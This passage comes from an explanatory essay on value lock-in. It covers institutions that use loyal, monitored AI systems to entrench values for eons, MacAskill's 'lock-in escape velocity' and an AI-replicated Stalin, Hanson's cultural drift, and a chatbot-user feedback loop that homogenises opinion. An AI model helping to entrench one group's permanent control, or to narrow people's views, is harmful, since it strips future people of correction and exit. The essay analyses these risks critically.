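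The grandmother's case shows a limit of this method. Her view of trout could depend on the order of her experiences, so the result of a vote among her copies would depend on how many had each history. Finnveden and colleagues treat such dependence on order as a possible sign of drift, and admit that comparing copies may not remove all arbitrariness. They add that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems from considering the troublesome question. It could even halt philosophy altogether, which would let it keep values that could not survive scrutiny. Institutions that pursued philosophy might all converge on similar values.

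Finally, the institution would have to survive enemies and natural disasters. The argument depends on it already having undisputed military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems could then do the work of soldiers and officials, so the institution would not have to fear a mutiny. They could also outnumber and watch everyone else, and spare copies would let the institution recover from an asteroid or a volcanic eruption. The main remaining threat is a powerful alien civilisation.

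Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storage and defence, and less confident about keeping AI systems faithful to the values. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They mostly leave open whether anyone would want to build such a society. Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on the idea of such stability to argue that this could be the most important century. He conceded in *Weak point in most important century lock-in* (2021) that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

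The case for lock-in depends largely on the assumption that the institution is dominant. A griefbot changes partly because its operator cannot stop a supplier from retiring the underlying model. An institution that controlled the suppliers could keep the same model forever. So the difficulty of keeping a replica stable for forty years is weak evidence that a government with far more money and power would fail to keep its own system stable.

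### MacAskill's case for keeping the future open

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill warned about locking in values early. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his comparison of society to hot glass, which people can still shape but which may set into something beautiful or deformed. If lock-in is coming anyway, MacAskill wants the values that win to be open-minded and exploratory. He thinks it would be even better to remove the risk of permanently entrenching anyone's values.

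The glass comparison depends on claims that critics dispute, including that society is unusually easy to shape now and that people can influence which values the future will have. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) also argues that MacAskill is politically obtuse because he pays too little attention to conscience.

MacAskill returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argues that our actions could have very long-lasting effects even if they don't cause extinction. Many people expect such effects to fade over time, as they seem to have done in the past. He compares this to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Past rulers lost control of the future partly because they died and could not choose the next generation's values, and AI could remove both limits.

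He imagines a government that puts an AI in charge of enforcing its constitution and periodically reloads the original version to check that later versions have not strayed. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of leaving the US Constitution to the Supreme Court. Originalists might welcome this, but it would give the founders more authority than originalism does, because a preserved Madison could rule on questions that nobody had ratified an answer to.

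A regime could secure permanent control in stages, by securing ten years of power, using them to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which is about ten thousand years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually.

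MacAskill recognises that refusing to lock anything in also has risks. People who value democracy may think it reckless to leave the way open for fascists. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to protect basic human rights permanently. They also describe an institution that would resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

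Votes would be a weak safeguard if the institution also designed the voters. MacAskill thinks that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that a post-AGI dictator's subjects would probably approve of the regime because someone had designed them to. Their approval would be as uninformative as the consent of a simulated grandmother if an operator had kept running her until she agreed.

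A reader's review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but says many of the proposed interventions may have no effect. Forethought lists two publications from January 2026 in which MacAskill continues the work, *Viatopia* and *AGI and World Government*, written with Rose Hadshar.

### Hanson's worry about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries more about values that change too easily. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he agreed with most of MacAskill's book but thought that its account of lock-in mixed up different things. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because people are now healthy, rich and mostly at peace, even badly adapted cultures hardly ever die out. Meanwhile, people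 admire activists who push for large changes that have little to do with whether a culture can sustain itself.

Hanson calls the result cultural drift. It differs from the drift of a replica whose values change by accident, because activists choose many of the individual changes, even though nobody chooses where they lead overall.

An invented example shows why he values variety. Suppose one new custom in ten eventually ruins the society that adopts it. If a thousand separate cultures each try a different custom, about a hundred will be ruined and the rest can learn from them. If the whole world shares one culture and adopts one custom, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will be ruined, with no healthy society left to copy.

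Hanson predicts that groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, could come to dominate. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* includes the sceptical reply that a lot can happen in a century, and that the Amish might become more liberal as their numbers grow. A culture's survival is also a poor test of its values, since a society can last for centuries by oppressing people effectively.

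Freezing today's values would not satisfy Hanson, who says in a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* that he now sees his own culture as "broken" and can't stay loyal to it. On his account, locking in the values of a single world culture could make its mistakes permanent. He and MacAskill disagree about whether fast change is the danger, but both have reason to fear a world with no rival cultures. After drift, a replica's operator can at least return to an archive, but people don't agree on a date when their culture's values were right.

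### A feedback loop between people and chatbots

Values could also become more uniform without anyone seizing power. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots learn opinions from their users and repeat them with an air of authority. The users become more confident in those opinions, and developers then train new models on what the users write.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making new measurements but also listens to the AI, which pools everyone's beliefs. λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. People treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own views, so they count the same measurements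 twice. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, this is 0.25, so old opinions fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4, so old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. The threshold is 1, which 100 people would cross if both weights were just above 0.1.

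Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give each voice less weight in a larger crowd, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. Their model also assumes that there is a right answer and that people can measure it. There may be no similar measurement to correct a moral opinion, so a feedback loop might entrench it more easily, but it would also be harder to show that the group was wrong.

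They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, using opinions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an apparent expert, which was the same model summarising what they all believed. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring, and the average opinion on it rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and gave them no new evidence that might have moved their opinions back.

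The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from one year and measured the variety of ideas in users' messages. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six ways of measuring the effect suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops. A user may also write about fewer subjects without having changed any beliefs.

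Replicas could strengthen such a loop. Thousands of replicas running on one underlying model would share its leanings, even though they would seem to offer separate opinions. If developers trained the next model on the replicas' answers, they would count those leanings thousands of times.

### When one frozen person is dangerous

A frozen opinion can do more harm when it makes decisions for people who have no way to avoid them.

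| | A grandmother's griefbot | A replica that controls a company | Values that control a civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Comments on dinner | Hires staff and closes factories | Makes and enforces the law |
| Diversity | Relatives can hold other views | Other companies can try other methods | Few or no rivals remain |
| Consent | She can agree to it for herself | The owner agrees, but the workers may not | The founders decide for people not yet born |
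| Exit | Close the app | Resign or sell shares, often at a cost | Nowhere else to go |
| Correction | The family can ignore it | A court or regulator may step in | Change has to come from within |

Suppose a woman who owns 51 per cent of a company that makes petrol engines leaves her votes to a frozen replica. The company has thousands of other shareholders, but they can never outvote it. If the replica votes against making electric motors because she thought them a fad, her employees may lose their jobs. The damage is limited because other companies will make the motors and the employees may find work there. If she had left the replica control of every engine maker in the world, there would be no other engine maker to limit the damage.

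The single-person case carries over most clearly when the person is a ruler. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and the regime might have lasted indefinitely unless outsiders intervened. Even a poor imitation of Stalin would be dangerous if it commanded a loyal army, and much more dangerous than a perfect one with no power. MacAskill also expects less moral progress under a dictatorship, because a dictator need not listen to opposing arguments.

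Opinions differ about how much death limits such rulers today. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would have ruled only four more years without ageing. Coups, wars and rebellions presumably remove many dictators before old age does. An immortal ruler would still face those threats, which is why the loyalty of the army and police matters so much in MacAskill's example.

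Consent does not carry over easily from the smaller cases either. Parfit's nobleman was giving away estates he expected to inherit. Founders who fix the values of a whole civilisation are more like a nobleman who signs away his neighbours' land as well. Even replicas that represented the founders perfectly would show only what the founders wanted.

### Many replicas with an equal say

Replicas could also have a large combined effect when none has any special power. Suppose a population stays constant, 1 per cent of people die each year, and each of them leaves a frozen replica with the same say as a living person. After t years there are 0.01t replicas for every living person, so the dead hold this share of all voices:

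0.01t ÷ (1 + 0.01t).

After 40 years, this is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29 per cent. The table also shows how much support a proposal would need among the living to win a majority if only 20 per cent of the replicas favoured it.

| Years | Share held by the dead | Support needed among the living |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | More than 53% |
| 40 | 29% | More than 62% |
| 100 | 50% | More than 80% |
| 200 | 67% | Impossible |

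The figures in the last column are pessimistic if opinion has been changing gradually, because people who died recently would be more favourable to the change than those who died long ago. In the earlier invented country, support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 to 60 per cent while 15 adults died, 3 of them supporters. Counting their replicas would put support at 55 per cent, so the replicas would have slowed the change but not blocked it.

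New questions could be worse, because if none of the archives contained an answer, the underlying model would supply one, possibly the same one for every replica. After 40 years there would be 40 replicas for every 100 living people. If the replicas all voted together, their side would need just over 30 of those 100 people to win, and the other side would need more than 70. The company that trained the model could then decide many close votes, perhaps without meaning to.

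Updating the replicas to follow living opinion would stop them from holding it back. But they would then only add to the existing majority, and whoever controlled the updates could control 29 per cent of the voices. Alternatively, switching off each replica after 20 years would cap the dead's share at 17 per cent.

Replicas could have an equal say without a legal vote if they influenced opinion by advising people, posting online or writing text that developers use to train models. Their share of the voices would matter much less if people gave them little attention.

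### What happened when eminent scientists died

Research on scientists gives some evidence that long-lasting incumbents can hold back new ideas. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, preserving people and their values could slow it.

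*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared about 3,000 narrow research fields where these scientists had worked with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, relative to the comparison fields, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Most of the increase came from people who had done little work in the field before. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

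The eminent scientists seldom controlled money or journals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders published about 13 per cent more papers after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists and about 4 per cent more after the deaths of the others, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

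Azoulay and colleagues found that, after one of the more highly cited scientists died, outsiders' papers in the field rose by about 14 per cent if few or none of the scientist's co-authors had sat on grant panels. They found no clear rise if more of the co-authors had. This comparison shows only a correlation, but it suggests that surviving colleagues can protect a dead scientist's approach.

The deaths also did not clearly increase the amount of research. The number of papers in the affected fields rose by an estimated 5.2 per cent, but this could have been due to chance, and the newcomers wrote less in other fields. Azoulay and colleagues think the eminent scientists probably did more good than harm over their careers, and warn against applying the results to sciences organised differently. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that such scientists tend to keep their position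 "a bit too long".

None of these scientists left a replica, so the study can't show whether one would have the same effect. A replica that only explained its subject's old papers to students would probably deter nobody. But if a funding agency used a replica to assess grant applications, outsiders might stay away as they did during the scientist's lifetime. The agency would probably ask the scientist's former co-authors to maintain it, and they could defend the old approach in the dead scientist's name as well as their own.
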